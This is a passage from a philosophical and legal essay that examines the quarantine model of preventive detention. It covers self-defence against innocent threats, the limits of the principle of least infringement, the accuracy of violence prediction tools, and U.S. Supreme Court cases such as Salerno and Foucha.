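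Caruso is less convincing on forfeiture. Walen says that people may lose their protection against being used as a means, either by waiving it or by forfeiting it, and that neither is possible if past acts are irrelevant. Caruso replies that a skeptic can still recognise prior consent. That explains waiver but not forfeiture, since a rapist does not consent to losing his protection. Caruso could borrow from Hart here. If the law states in advance that people who commit certain crimes lose the presumption, and a man could have kept it by obeying, it may be fair to withdraw it whether or not he deserves to suffer. A skeptic could then accept much of Walen's scheme without his retributivism.

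Caruso already accepts something like the presumption. He takes from Jean Floud and Warren Young's 1981 book on dangerousness the idea that people who have committed no crime are entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, which protects them from preventive detention just as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment. He adds that the state would probably misuse a power to detain people who had done nothing, and that screening them for violent tendencies could be seriously invasive. He also thinks the question rarely comes up. For example, a would-be school shooter who posts a video of his plans has probably committed an offence by doing so, and a stalker often breaks privacy laws before he turns violent.

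For people with no criminal record, then, Caruso and Morse would usually reach the same result, but they would disagree about the man who has served his sentence for rape. Morse would release him unless prosecutors could convict him of a new crime. Caruso would hold him for as long as the state could keep proving that he was dangerous. Walen's position lies between theirs, since the gravity of the man's crimes would limit how long he could be held.

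McCormick doubts that Caruso can defend even the protection he gives to people who have not offended. Caruso says that innocent people pose no threat and so may not be detained. She objects that if nobody deserves blame, everyone is innocent, including people who have committed violent crimes. Caruso can reply that by "innocent" he means harmless, but then only the presumption of harmlessness protects a young man whom doctors have diagnosed as a psychopath and who may well be dangerous.

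How well the presumption protects the young man depends on why he has it. If the reason is that tests are unreliable, a much better test would weaken his protection, and Caruso concedes that the evidence could be strong enough in some hypothetical cases. But Caruso also says that respect for persons requires the presumption. If that reason is sufficient, the young man should stay free even when the test is accurate, because he can still decide not to hurt anyone. This position would be hard to distinguish from Morris's claim that others must let a person's choices determine what happens to him.

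## Whether self-defence permits harm to a threat who is not at fault

Caruso allows the state to limit a person's liberty only in accordance with the right of self-defence. Many people would say that the victim of a mugging may hurt the mugger because the mugger is at fault. Pereboom and Caruso need the right to apply much more broadly, because a carrier of disease has usually done nothing wrong, and on their view even the mugger does not deserve to be harmed. Philosophers call someone who endangers others through no fault of his own an innocent threat, and they have long disagreed about whether anyone may harm such a person in self-defence.

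The standard example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The wind blows a man down a well where a woman is trapped at the bottom. If he lands on her, she will die, but her body will cushion his fall and he will survive. She cannot move aside, but she has a ray gun that would vaporise him. Most people think she may fire it, even though he has done nothing wrong and has not acted at all.

The woman does not have to believe that the man deserves to die. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) separates desert from moral liability, a notion he borrows from law. If someone deserves to be killed, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger. If he is merely liable to be killed, killing him to save someone would not wrong him, but there is no reason to do it otherwise. A free will skeptic can accept liability of this kind. The dispute is about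 what, if anything, a person must have done to become liable.

### The man in the well

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Self-Defense" (1991) that a person need not have done anything to lose his right not to be killed. As McMahan explains her view, the falling man will violate the woman's right not to be killed unless she stops him, so he has no right that she not kill him. On this view, all that matters is the harm one person is about to cause another. This would suit Pereboom and Caruso, because it covers every dangerous person, whatever made him dangerous.

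But a falling boulder would also kill the woman, and nobody thinks boulders violate rights. Thomson held that a right consists in moral constraints on other people, and a falling man can't obey a constraint any more than a boulder can. McMahan adds that if the man merely broke the woman's leg, he wouldn't owe damages under any form of strict liability. It would be odd if someone who owed nothing for a broken leg had lost his right to life.

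Michael Otsuka thinks the woman may not shoot. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013) restates an argument he first made in 1994. A runaway trolley is heading for the woman, who has a powerful grenade. Otsuka thinks she may not throw it if the explosion would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. He then puts the same person inside the trolley and says that the change of location should make no moral difference. Finally, he removes the trolley, so that the person's own falling body is the danger. If killing him inside the trolley was wrong, Otsuka does not see how killing him here could be right, and he concludes that the falling man is morally on a par with a bystander.

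Someone who is sure that the woman may shoot the falling man can reverse this argument and conclude that she may also kill the bystander. Otsuka considers this reply in a later book, but Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003) objects that he does not raise it where it is strongest. Looking for a clearer case to start from, he has since settled on one of Thomson's, in which a woman can escape a subway train only by forcing her way into a small alcove and crushing the person already there. Crushing that person does seem wrong, and few people would give up that judgment to defend shooting the falling man.

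McMahan agrees with Otsuka about the falling man, but thinks that some innocent threats are liable. He imagines a driver who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. A freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. The driver is not negligent, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people, and the pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on him. McMahan admits that this difference is slight, but thinks it is enough to make the driver liable, because one of them must suffer all the harm and it is fairer that the driver should.

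The woman who had her first seizure at the wheel is in much the same position. English law would not make her pay for the pedestrian's broken leg, and McMahan concedes that his driver would not owe damages either. He thinks the law would be more just if it made such drivers pay, though he accepts that this might have bad effects.

By contrast, a man is not liable if he is about to press a button on his phone that a villain has wired to a bomb, because he had no way of knowing that a phone call could endanger anyone. Otsuka draws the same distinction and explains it by two kinds of luck. A gambler who loses at roulette took a risk he could have declined, whereas a diner whose table is in the path of a meteorite did not.

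But ordinary life is full of small risks that people could choose not to take. McMahan mentions someone who has no symptoms but goes out in public carrying a flu virus, which might kill a baby or a very old person. If a man can lose his right to life by driving carefully, it seems he could also lose it by going shopping in winter. McMahan answers that the driver still has no positive justification for doing what will kill the pedestrian, and he admits that most people have only weak intuitions about the case. It is much easier to believe that almost everyone is a little liable when liability means a few days at home than when it means death, where the claim is hard to believe.

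### Removing a danger and using a person

The woman in the well would be safe if the falling man had never been there, whereas someone who grabs a passer-by as a shield against a javelin needs him there. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that harming people to use them is harder to justify than harming them to remove a danger or obstacle they present.

Detaining a man so that he cannot attack anyone removes a danger, because other people would be just as safe if he had never existed. If the state instead detains him to frighten other would-be attackers, it uses him, because without him it would have no example. This difference explains why Pereboom and Caruso can defend incapacitation while objecting that deterrence may treat people merely as a means. Harming a man to discourage him from attacking again is closer to removing a danger, since he is its source.

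Removing a danger may still be wrong. Helen Frowe argues that Quinn's distinction defeats Otsuka's comparison, because killing a bystander always uses him, unlike killing a threat. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan 2018) gives the counterexample of a hiker on a narrow, wobbly bridge. A man fleeing a murderer can cross only by shaking her off. He would not be using her, since he would be better off if she were somewhere else, but he is still not permitted to kill her.

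Frowe agrees about the hiker but thinks the falling man is different because his own body would kill the woman. If he could steer away from her by accepting some harm to himself, he would have to, and Frowe holds that people must accept more harm to stop their own bodies from killing someone than to prevent a death in which they play no direct part. The woman may then impose on him the harm he would have a duty to accept, and Frowe justifies the rest of the harm of killing him as the lesser evil. McMahan replies that a man who cannot steer has no duty to steer. Even if the man could steer, McMahan thinks, he would have to accept no more harm to save the woman than a stranger who was able to save her.

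McMahan also considers a case in which the man has already landed, and the woman will soon die of her injuries unless a surgeon gives her one of the man's vital organs. The surgeon may not kill him for it, and McMahan thinks it would therefore have been wrong to kill him a moment earlier, because he was no more responsible for the danger then. Frowe can reply that the surgeon would be using the man's body, unlike someone who kills him with the ray gun, and McMahan concedes that most people would probably agree with her. But Victor Tadros, who once defended harming innocent threats for reasons like Frowe's, has changed his mind.

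Even if the woman may shoot, officials might not have the same permission. Jonathan Quong thinks that people may give some priority to their own lives, which would support the woman's permission to shoot but not that of a passer-by with nothing at stake. McMahan thinks that if the two were unconscious, a passer-by would do wrong to vaporise one to save the other. A health authority or a prison service is always in the passer-by's position. So Pereboom and Caruso need a right to defend others that does not depend on people being allowed to favour their own lives.

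### A patient, a man with rages and a robber

Suppose the state wants to restrain a woman with infectious tuberculosis, a man who cannot control his violent rages, and a competent man who has committed several violent robberies and means to commit more. On Thomson's view, restraint wrongs none of the three as long as it is necessary and proportionate, because each will violate other people's rights if nobody intervenes.

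On Otsuka's and McMahan's views, the woman is not liable while she has no way of knowing that she is infectious. McMahan says that someone who can avoid killing without unreasonable sacrifice, and refuses, becomes liable by refusing, even if she was not responsible for becoming dangerous. So the woman is liable if she goes back to work coughing after her diagnosis. If she is ready to take every precaution and the authorities isolate her anyway, they cannot say that she has lost her right to go out.

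The man in a rage resembles a child soldier whom McMahan describes, a boy of about twelve whose captors have abducted, brutalised and drugged him and lied to him about the enemy. Common opinion and traditional just war theory allow a soldier to shoot the boy to save his own life, but McMahan does not. Between rages, though, the man may be quite capable of looking after himself. If he stops taking pills that work, knowing what will follow, he has risked other people's safety, as the man who hid his seizures did. If no treatment has ever worked, he is as innocent as a bystander.

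The robber is liable on every view, and on McMahan's his culpability makes him liable to more harm than the careful driver. Pereboom and Caruso's quarantine argument starts with the carrier, as the case everyone accepts, and reasons from her to the criminal. For Otsuka and McMahan, the criminal is instead the easy case, and quarantining the carrier needs a separate justification.

However, a skeptic may not be able to treat the robber as the easy case. Otsuka counts people as responsible if they are sane, can control what they do and know the probable results, and skeptics grant that many offenders meet this standard. But Otsuka thinks it fair for the harm to fall on such people because they took a risk they could have declined, and Caruso, following Levy, regards that choice as luck too. If Caruso is right, the robber begins to resemble the man in the well, and Otsuka's argument in *Killing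 the innocent in self-defense* (1994) protects them both.

Pereboom and Caruso could accept Thomson's view that people have rights even against someone who threatens them only as a boulder would, or they could borrow from Hart and say that a fair chance to avoid restraint matters even if nobody ultimately makes himself who he is. The second option seems better to me, but it gives the state less reason to confine people who never had that chance.

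### When the danger is only a forecast

The falling man will kill the woman within seconds, but officials who detain people seldom know anything so definite. McMahan thinks imposing a risk is not enough to make someone liable. If two careful drivers are on the road and one car swerves out of control towards the other, both drivers imposed the same risk, but only the driver of the swerving car becomes liable. By the same reasoning, a man who would never have attacked anyone is not liable, however dangerous he looks. McMahan leaves open whether someone who already intends a future killing is liable, and whether it matters that he is preparing for it.

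One might instead argue that the officials are excused, even if they are not justified. McMahan imagines a villain who aims a gun at his victim. Both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty. On one view, if the victim shoots him, she has a full excuse but no justification. Officials who detained a harmless man on strong evidence might claim the same excuse. They could not claim it for detaining everyone picked out by a poor test. With the 90% accurate test discussed earlier, eleven of every twelve detainees would be harmless, so an official who knew this could not reasonably believe that any particular detainee was an attacker.

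Pereboom and Caruso imagine a much better test, a brain scan showing that a man who has never offended is virtually certain to rape and murder in the near future. Neither drugs nor monitoring would stop him. They say their account might endorse detaining him in comfortable conditions, although the danger that a state would misuse this power could outweigh the gain in safety. They argue from the case of the man whom someone has drugged. Nearly everyone would detain that man for the week the drug takes to wear off, but the brain-scan case includes no stated time for release.

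A week's detention is a small harm to impose on anyone to prevent a murder. But if each real attacker caught by the 90% test would have committed one serious assault, holding all twelve detainees for ten years would take away 120 years of liberty for every assault prevented. Long confinement is also harder to defend as necessary, because the woman in the well has a few seconds and one weapon, whereas a state that has held a man for five years has had that time to find a treatment or a safe way to supervise him.

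### What the state owes to people it confines

Otsuka's and McMahan's views do not forbid quarantine. Harming someone who is not liable to harm may still be justified as the lesser evil when the harm is much less bad than what it prevents. Isolating a patient for a few weeks to prevent several deaths from tuberculosis easily meets that standard, although killing one person to save another does not.

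McMahan's early paper *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) describes cases of killing as the hardest because the parties cannot divide the burdens between them. In cases of confinement, they can. McMahan later suggests that if the pedestrian could save her life by accepting a minor injury and inflicting a nonlethal one on the driver, she might have to do so rather than kill him. For quarantine, this would mean that the public should sometimes accept a little more risk, or pay for home visits by nurses, before locking up a faultless person. That goes beyond the principle of least infringement, which never requires the public to give up adequate protection.

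A justified harm can still wrong the person who suffers it. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who bombs a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians across a neutral border. Even if the raid is justified, the civilians have done nothing to lose their rights, and McMahan thinks they may shoot the plane down. A patient in quarantine can also say that the state has overridden a right she still has, though she cannot claim a similar right to break out if she would infect strangers on her way home.

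This gives her a claim to compensation. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to reach a fire extinguisher may be doing the right thing, but still has to pay for the window. McMahan says, however, that people sometimes have a duty to bear a small harm to save a life, and then have no right against it. Even so, the patient has not forfeited anything, and if everyone benefits from her isolation, it is hard to see why she alone should bear the lost wages. How much the state owes would depend on how the person became dangerous. Otsuka points out that a gambler cannot demand compensation on the same basis as someone hit by a meteorite. A woman who caught tuberculosis on a bus therefore has a better claim than a man who threw away his pills, and the robber may have none.

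Pereboom and Caruso accept that fairness requires the state to treat the people it detains and to try to make them safe for release, but they resist the claim that it also owes them compensation. Saul Smilansky argues that if nobody deserves the hardship of confinement, the state must compensate for it by making confinement as pleasant as possible. Pereboom and Caruso reply that if there is no basic desert, nobody has a basic desert claim to compensation either. That answers Smilansky only if the claim rests on desert. The patient's claim rests on a right that the state has overridden for other people's benefit, and Pereboom and Caruso also rely on rights when they justify detention. They say that detainees have a weighty right to live a fulfilling life, which would entitle the patient to decent conditions and something worthwhile to do, but not to her wages.

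Otsuka could refuse to compensate the robber because the robber chose to take the risk. Skeptics who think that even this choice was bad luck cannot refuse so easily. They may owe compensation to everyone they detain, including the most violent, and compensated custody might not deter many people from robbery.

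## What limits restraint when desert does not

Judges who punish people for what they deserve may not punish someone who did nothing wrong or give a thief a murderer's sentence. Pereboom and Caruso reject desert and replace its limits mainly with the principle of least infringement, under which the state may use only the mildest restraint that adequately protects the public. Some critics think this principle permits confinement that desert would forbid. Saul Smilansky thinks the principle would also require the state to make confinement so pleasant that it deterred nobody.

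### A diagnosis in childhood

McCormick raises the case of psychopaths, who make up a disproportionate share of people imprisoned for violent crimes. Reducing poverty is unlikely to change them, and doctors often notice the signs early. If the state's main aim is to prevent harm, the obvious policy is to confine them as soon as they seem dangerous, even as children. Caruso suggests offering psychopaths in custody neurofeedback, in which they watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to alter it. McCormick doubts that anyone could freely refuse this if the alternative were lifelong confinement. She also worries about people who are merely poor, because Caruso links crime to poverty and abuse. A state that confined people according to risk might lock up the victims of the injustices he wants to remedy.

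Caruso (2023), in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, replies that psychologists recognise psychopathy only in adults. In children they diagnose callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others, and not all of these children grow up to be psychopaths. He would help them with their present behaviour, and he warns that labelling them as future criminals would stigmatise them. He would let them refuse therapy, and compares them to a pupil with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, whom an American public school may not force to take medication but may expel for bad behaviour. With this comparison he concedes much of McCormick's point, because a pupil who faces expulsion is already under pressure to take the medication, and confinement is a far heavier threat.

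McCormick complains that if nobody deserves blame, everyone is innocent. This complaint is easiest to answer for people who did not commit the crime. If Fred shot Bertrand, Caruso says, the state may not confine Sally for it, and it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it has the right person. It is less clear that he can keep such a high standard of proof. Lemos argued that if criminals deserve confinement no more than other people do, the state should accept weaker evidence of guilt to prevent more crime. Pereboom and Caruso replied that the standard would fall little, if at all, and that gentler treatment would offset the change. A retributivist would reject this answer because an innocent person does not deserve even a gentle sentence.

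The rule that protects Sally does not help a young man who has committed no crime but may commit one later, so Caruso gives him the presumption of harmlessness. The presumption rests on uncertainty, which Caruso explains by comparing the causes of violence to the dials on a combination lock. Even with nineteen of twenty dials in place, the lock stays shut until the last one turns, and nobody knows whether or when it will. Caruso would therefore let the state use predictive data to plan services, but never to choose whom to confine.

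Caruso would detain the drugged man because the drug has destroyed the man's ability to respond to reasons, not just because the man is almost certain to kill. He thinks a competent person should normally stay free until he commits a crime. This is a strong limit, and Caruso does not derive it from least infringement. It also makes psychopathy a harder case for him than he admits. If Morse is right that severe psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons, the diagnosis that makes a young man seem dangerous also weakens his claim to stay free until he acts. The young man's main protection would then be that the test is unreliable.

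### A small offence and a long danger

Suppose a man punches a stranger outside a bar and does little damage. A retributivist might give him a few weeks in jail. But experts who assess him think he is likely to do something much worse one day. Under the quarantine model, the punch gives the state a reason to examine him, and the danger he poses then determines how long it may hold him, which could be decades.

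Pereboom and Caruso usually answer this worry with the example of a persistent shoplifter, whom they would only monitor. That answer works because the worst anyone fears from him is more shoplifting. But the experts think the man outside the bar may become as dangerous as the serial rapists and mass murderers whom Pereboom and Caruso would hold indefinitely.

Caruso would make the state prove at regular intervals that a detainee is still dangerous. Lavazza, Levin and Farina (2023), in *The Quarantine Model and its Limits*, doubt that this would prevent indefinite detention. At each review, a few more years in custody will seem a lesser evil than even a small chance of another terrible crime.

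Suppose officials think a man has a 5% chance of killing someone in the next five years if they release him. If the victim would lose forty years of life, the expected loss from releasing him is two years, while keeping him in custody takes five years from him. On this crude count, the officials should let him go. They may still refuse, because everyone will hear about it if he kills someone after his release, but nobody will ever know if they detain a man who would have done no harm.

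Caruso's maximum of about 20 years would give the man outside the bar some protection, but the same maximum applies to murder, and Caruso allows exceptions. Corrado's fixed terms would protect him better. Knowing the penalty in advance, as Hart wanted, would help him less, because a legislature could announce life imprisonment for a punch.

Bentham's reason for keeping the maximum penalty for a punch low does not depend on desert. If a punch can carry as severe a penalty as a stabbing, a man in a fight has less reason to stop at a punch. This is a good reason, but it depends on deterrence, which Caruso does not want the state to pursue for its own sake.

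### Funishment

Smilansky (2011), in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, objects that skeptics would have to treat offenders too well, a result he calls "funishment". According to Kimberly Ferzan's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he argues that there will still be criminals if nobody has free will, and that society will have to keep them apart from everyone else and compensate them for a hardship they do not deserve. The places that hold them would have to be as secure as prisons but otherwise resemble five-star hotels. As these places became more attractive, more people would commit crimes, and law-abiding citizens would pay for ever more luxury while becoming less safe. Smilansky concludes that skepticism is self-defeating in practice, though it could still be true.

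The argument depends heavily on how much compensation the state owes. Full compensation, if the state could provide it, would leave a detainee no worse off than if he had stayed free, so the prospect of custody could not deter him. Vilhauer, in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, describes an even worse outcome for the skeptic, in which the compensation is generous enough to encourage crime. Anything less than full compensation would leave some deterrent. Few people would trade ten years of freedom for ten years in a hotel they could not leave, although a homeless person might.

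Pereboom and Caruso reply that detainees have a right to a fulfilling life, but that such a life does not require a five-star hotel. Levy suggests that a skeptic who judges policies by their consequences would treat offenders no worse than the best overall outcome requires, counting offenders' welfare along with everyone else's. Since more crime would be a bad outcome, this skeptic could stop improving the accommodation well before anyone committed a crime to get in.

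In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) replies that people keep their claim to justice when desert disappears. He thinks morality starts from a baseline on which everyone counts as innocent, and that desert justifies departures from it. If nobody can become guilty, everyone stays at the baseline, and making anyone suffer is unjust. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing is unjust if nobody deserves anything. Pereboom and Caruso can say that self-defence also justifies departures from the baseline, but they would still have to answer a claim to compensation based on the detainee's rights.

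Caruso and Pereboom also disagree about deterrence. According to Lavazza and colleagues, Caruso accepts whatever deterrence results from confining dangerous people, but thinks the state should aim for no more. Pereboom has suggested adding fines and short prison terms to discourage others.

This difference matters most for people who commit a single grave crime and are then harmless. Farina and colleagues give the example of Vitaly Kaloev, a Russian architect with no criminal history. His family died when two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002, and two years later he killed the air traffic controller he held responsible. He had no quarrel with anyone else and committed no further crime after his release from prison. If officials could have been sure at the time that he would not reoffend, Caruso's model would have given them no reason to detain him. Other people planning revenge could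 work this out in advance, especially since a democracy would have to publish its criteria for deciding who is dangerous.

Pereboom considers such cases exceptional. Farina and colleagues reply that they are common wherever families pursue blood feuds, as in Albania. Feuds are not their best evidence, because one killing tends to provoke another, so the killer and his relatives may still be involved in a dangerous conflict. Farina and colleagues also argue that Pereboom's short prison terms would add a retributive element to his model, but a sentence meant to deter others need not imply that the offender deserves it. A more serious problem is that deterrence could justify much longer terms. If two years in prison did not deter revenge killings, Pereboom would need a reason not to try twenty. He would appeal to the rule against treating people merely as means, but a legislator could not use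 that rule to decide where between two and twenty years to stop.

### How well anyone can predict violence

Health authorities usually know when to release a patient from quarantine. Lavazza and colleagues note that someone exposed to Covid-19 could leave after about two weeks, or sooner if tests showed no infection. No comparable test can show that a man will not commit another assault, and the usual tools only estimate how likely he is to do so.

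Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 will be violent, and that a test flags 80% of them and 30% of the other 900. If the state confines everyone the test flags, it confines 350 people, of whom 80 would have been violent and 270 would have harmed no one. The other 20 who will be violent remain free.

Now suppose officials give the same test to 1,000 people who have already committed serious assaults, 400 of whom will do so again. The test correctly flags 320 of these and wrongly flags 180 of the others, so 36% of the detainees would have harmed no one, compared with 77% in the first group. This gives Caruso a practical reason to wait for a crime before confining anyone. But confining convicted offenders can still involve many mistakes. Lavazza and colleagues quote an example from the legal scholar Denise Meyerson, in which three quarters of 400 violent offenders will reoffend. A state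 that held them all would hold 100 people needlessly.

The same calculation makes it hard to treat groups equally. The test wrongly picks out 30% of the harmless people in each of the groups above, but a detainee from the first group is more than twice as likely to be harmless as one from the second. If officials adjusted the test to remove this difference, harmless people in one group would run a greater risk of detention than harmless people in the other. Lavazza and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Richard Berk and others, who concluded that no risk assessment can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

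In 2012, the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and his colleagues published a meta-analysis in the BMJ covering 73 samples and 24,827 people from 13 countries. Among people whom violence prediction tools classed as moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to offend violently. Among those classed as low risk, a median of 91% did not. About three-quarters of all the people in the samples did not offend, which makes the second figure less impressive. Fazel and his colleagues concluded that officials should not rely on these tools alone to decide detention, sentencing or release.

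Newer results are not much better. In 2022, Fazel and other colleagues reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools used in sentencing. Researchers commonly rate such a tool by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, this probability ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Most studies did not report how often the tools wrongly classed people as dangerous. Lavazza and colleagues think software that tests people's mental abilities is more promising, but it achieved only 0.70 in a 2020 study.

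Computer programs may still predict better than judges. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a commercial program used by American courts, predicted correctly about 65% of the time. Volunteers recruited online did about as well after reading a short description of each defendant, but they learned after each guess whether they were right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues withheld this information in a 2020 study, their volunteers did worse than the programs. Judges seldom get immediate feedback either.

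Researchers usually measure reoffending by arrests or convictions, and many assaults lead to neither. Some of the people they count as harmless were probably violent without getting caught, so these figures may somewhat understate how well the tools predict violence.

Caruso is sometimes too quick to draw conclusions about a person from statistics about a group. He thinks his model would probably recommend confining the student in McCormick's example, who commits a sexual assault at a party. He cites a study of 53 college campuses in which serial offenders committed more than 87% of sexual assaults involving alcohol. But the state needs to know what proportion of offenders will attack again. If 15 men committed 87 assaults between them and another 13 men committed one each, serial offenders would account for 87% of the assaults but only 54% of the offenders.

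### The patients New York had to move

Predictions about confined people are hard to check because confinement gives them little opportunity to prove the predictions wrong. The United States Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* gave researchers a rare chance to check such predictions. Johnnie Baxstrom had been serving a short sentence for assault in New York when a prison doctor certified him insane. After the sentence expired, the state kept him in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners without the jury review that it offered to other people facing commitment. The court held that this denied him the equal protection of the laws.

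As a result, New York moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals. Many people expected them to be extremely dangerous, and some hospitals trained their staff in judo before the patients arrived. The sociologist Henry Steadman and his colleagues followed the patients for four years. About 20% assaulted someone during that time, in hospital or outside, and about 3% went back to a secure hospital. Of 121 patients who returned to the community and spent an average of two and a half years there, courts convicted nine of a crime, but only one of a violent crime.

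Ordinary hospitals managed almost all of the 967 patients, so New York had been using a much more restrictive measure than it needed. These numbers do not show that the state could safely have released all of them, because doctors chose which patients could leave hospital and many had reached middle age in custody. Assaults by one patient in five are also serious for the staff and other patients.

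The state might have gone on doing this for decades if the court had not intervened. Officials who believe that only a secure hospital is adequate have no reason to try milder measures, and until they do, they have no evidence that such measures would work. Regular reviews help only if reviewers do not treat this lack of evidence as a reason to keep people in the hospital. A state that took least infringement seriously would have to test milder measures deliberately, for example by moving detainees into supervised housing a few at a time.

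### What least infringement leaves open

In some respects the principle protects offenders better than desert does. It forbids needless harshness and requires the state to release people who have become harmless, whereas a man who deserves ten years may have to serve all ten.

But the principle of least infringement applies only after someone has decided how much protection is adequate. If the public insists that none of the 1,000 people in the first example may commit a violent offence, the state would have to confine them all, because confining only the 350 whom the test picks out would leave 20 violent people free. If the public would accept 100 violent offenders in the community, the state need not confine anyone. Both policies could comply with the principle. Pereboom and Caruso also require restraint to be proportionate to the danger, which would count against confining everybody. But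 that requirement does not settle whether someone with a 23% chance of becoming violent, like each of the 350, is dangerous enough to lose his liberty.

The principle also does not require the state to wait for a crime before detaining someone, or to detain him for less time after a punch than after a murder. McCormick suspects that even the protection it does offer would sometimes give way to the right of self-defence. Caruso adds the presumption of harmlessness and respect for persons, which give him good reasons to wait for a crime. He has no equally good reason to keep detention short after a minor crime, except perhaps that long-term predictions are unreliable.

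McCormick suggests that further principles might solve these problems, though they would make the model messier. That trade-off seems worthwhile. A legislature that adopted the quarantine model would need to set a maximum period of detention for each offence and a minimum level of risk below which nobody could be detained. It would also have to keep to those limits after someone released under them committed a murder.

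## When preventive restraint is punishment under another name

When someone commits a murder soon after release from prison, legislators may respond by holding similar offenders past the end of their sentences and calling the extra years prevention. In the United States, the state may punish people only after a criminal trial, may not punish them twice for the same offence, and may not increase the punishment for an offence after it has been committed. None of these rules applies to a measure that judges accept as purely preventive.

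In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked why a jail term is a punishment but a parking ticket is only a penalty. Both are unpleasant, and officials impose both because someone broke a rule. As *Punishment as Language* explains, Feinberg thought that punishment conventionally expresses resentment, indignation and disapproval, and that a mere penalty does not. The unpleasant treatment itself usually expresses this condemnation, so that for a prisoner, "the very walls of his cell condemn him". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, condemnation has been widely accepted as a mark of punishment since then.

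Pomona College's *Feinberg's expressive theory* describes how Feinberg used the theory to expose governments that punish people while avoiding the legal limits on punishment. He also used it to explain why people tolerate strict liability when the sanction is a fine but not when it is imprisonment, which is close to the distinction Canadian judges drew.

Condemnation depends on convention, so a legislature cannot remove it by announcing that it condemns nobody. If the public sees a locked building as the place for people who have done something terrible, sending a man there condemns him regardless of the statute's wording. American judges, however, have mostly looked for other signs of punishment.

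### Seven factors

During the Second World War, Congress passed a law that automatically took citizenship from Americans who left the country or stayed abroad to avoid military service. Francisco Mendoza-Martinez had gone to Mexico to avoid the draft. He later served a prison sentence for draft evasion, and the government then tried to deport him. In *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the loss of citizenship was a punishment, so the government could not impose it without a criminal trial. His earlier prosecution did not meet this requirement because it had not covered the same charge.

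The Court listed seven questions that judges had traditionally considered:

- Does the measure restrain or disable the person?
- Have people historically regarded it as a punishment?
- Does it apply only to those who acted knowingly?
- Does it promote retribution and deterrence?
- Is the conduct that triggers it already a crime?
- Could it rationally serve some other purpose?
- Does it seem excessive for that purpose?

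The Court said that all seven factors were relevant and might point in different directions, but it neither explained how to weigh them nor applied them. Instead, it relied on the modern law's Civil War predecessor, which took away deserters' rights of citizenship "in addition to the other lawful penalties". Senators had openly debated that measure as a penalty. This clear record made the case easy, but a legislature that wants to avoid the same result can avoid leaving one.

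### Detention before trial

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that allowed judges to detain people awaiting trial if no bail conditions would keep others safe. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro as one of its captains. A judge ordered both men detained, and they argued that the law punished them before they were convicted.

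Six justices disagreed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist looked first for an express intention to punish and found none. He then considered whether detention had another purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. He accepted preventing danger as a legitimate aim and pointed to the limits on detention. It was available only for serious charges, the government had to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, another statute limited the time before trial, and detainees had to be housed apart from convicts where practicable. Rehnquist left open how long detention could last before it became punitive.

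He also listed other people whom the government may detain without a conviction, including enemy aliens in wartime, foreigners awaiting deportation, juveniles under arrest and people with dangerous mental illnesses. A public health law article, also titled *United States v. Salerno*, suggests that the Court may have been reviving a set of unrelated cases as precedents for a general law of prevention.

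Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the majority had simply redefined punishment as regulation. He said that, by the majority's reasoning, if Congress found that unemployed people committed much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night, it could impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. The majority could answer that such a curfew would be excessive because it would require no evidence about any particular person. But Marshall was right that a preventive purpose does little to distinguish regulation from punishment, because prisons also exist partly to prevent crime.

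Justice Thurgood Marshall's other main argument is harder to answer. If a jury acquitted Salerno, the government would have to let him go, however dangerous he seemed. Yet he was just as innocent in law before the verdict. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that a danger serious enough to justify emergency detention would justify it whether or not prosecutors had charged the man.

Marshall also described what happened to the two men while the appeal was pending. Another court sentenced Salerno to 100 years in prison, so the government no longer needed to detain him for trial. Officials had told a court that no conditions could make Cafaro safe, but they consented to his release on bail after he agreed to work secretly for the government. The text of the law would not have revealed that officials would drop their objection once a defendant became useful to them.

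### A sane man in a mental hospital

Terry Foucha broke into a house in Louisiana and fired a gun. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a secure hospital. Four years later, doctors there found no sign of mental illness. One thought Foucha had probably suffered a temporary drug-induced psychosis. But Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. Nobody would certify that he was safe, and Louisiana law required him to stay until he proved that he was not dangerous.

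In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), five justices ruled that the state could not keep Foucha in a psychiatric hospital. Justice Byron White reasoned that Louisiana could not punish him, because it had not convicted him, and could not commit him as a patient, because he was no longer ill. He noted that Louisiana's rules lacked the strict time limits in Salerno's case. White warned that if a personality disorder and a prediction of danger were enough to justify confinement, a state could also hold convicted criminals after they had completed their sentences.

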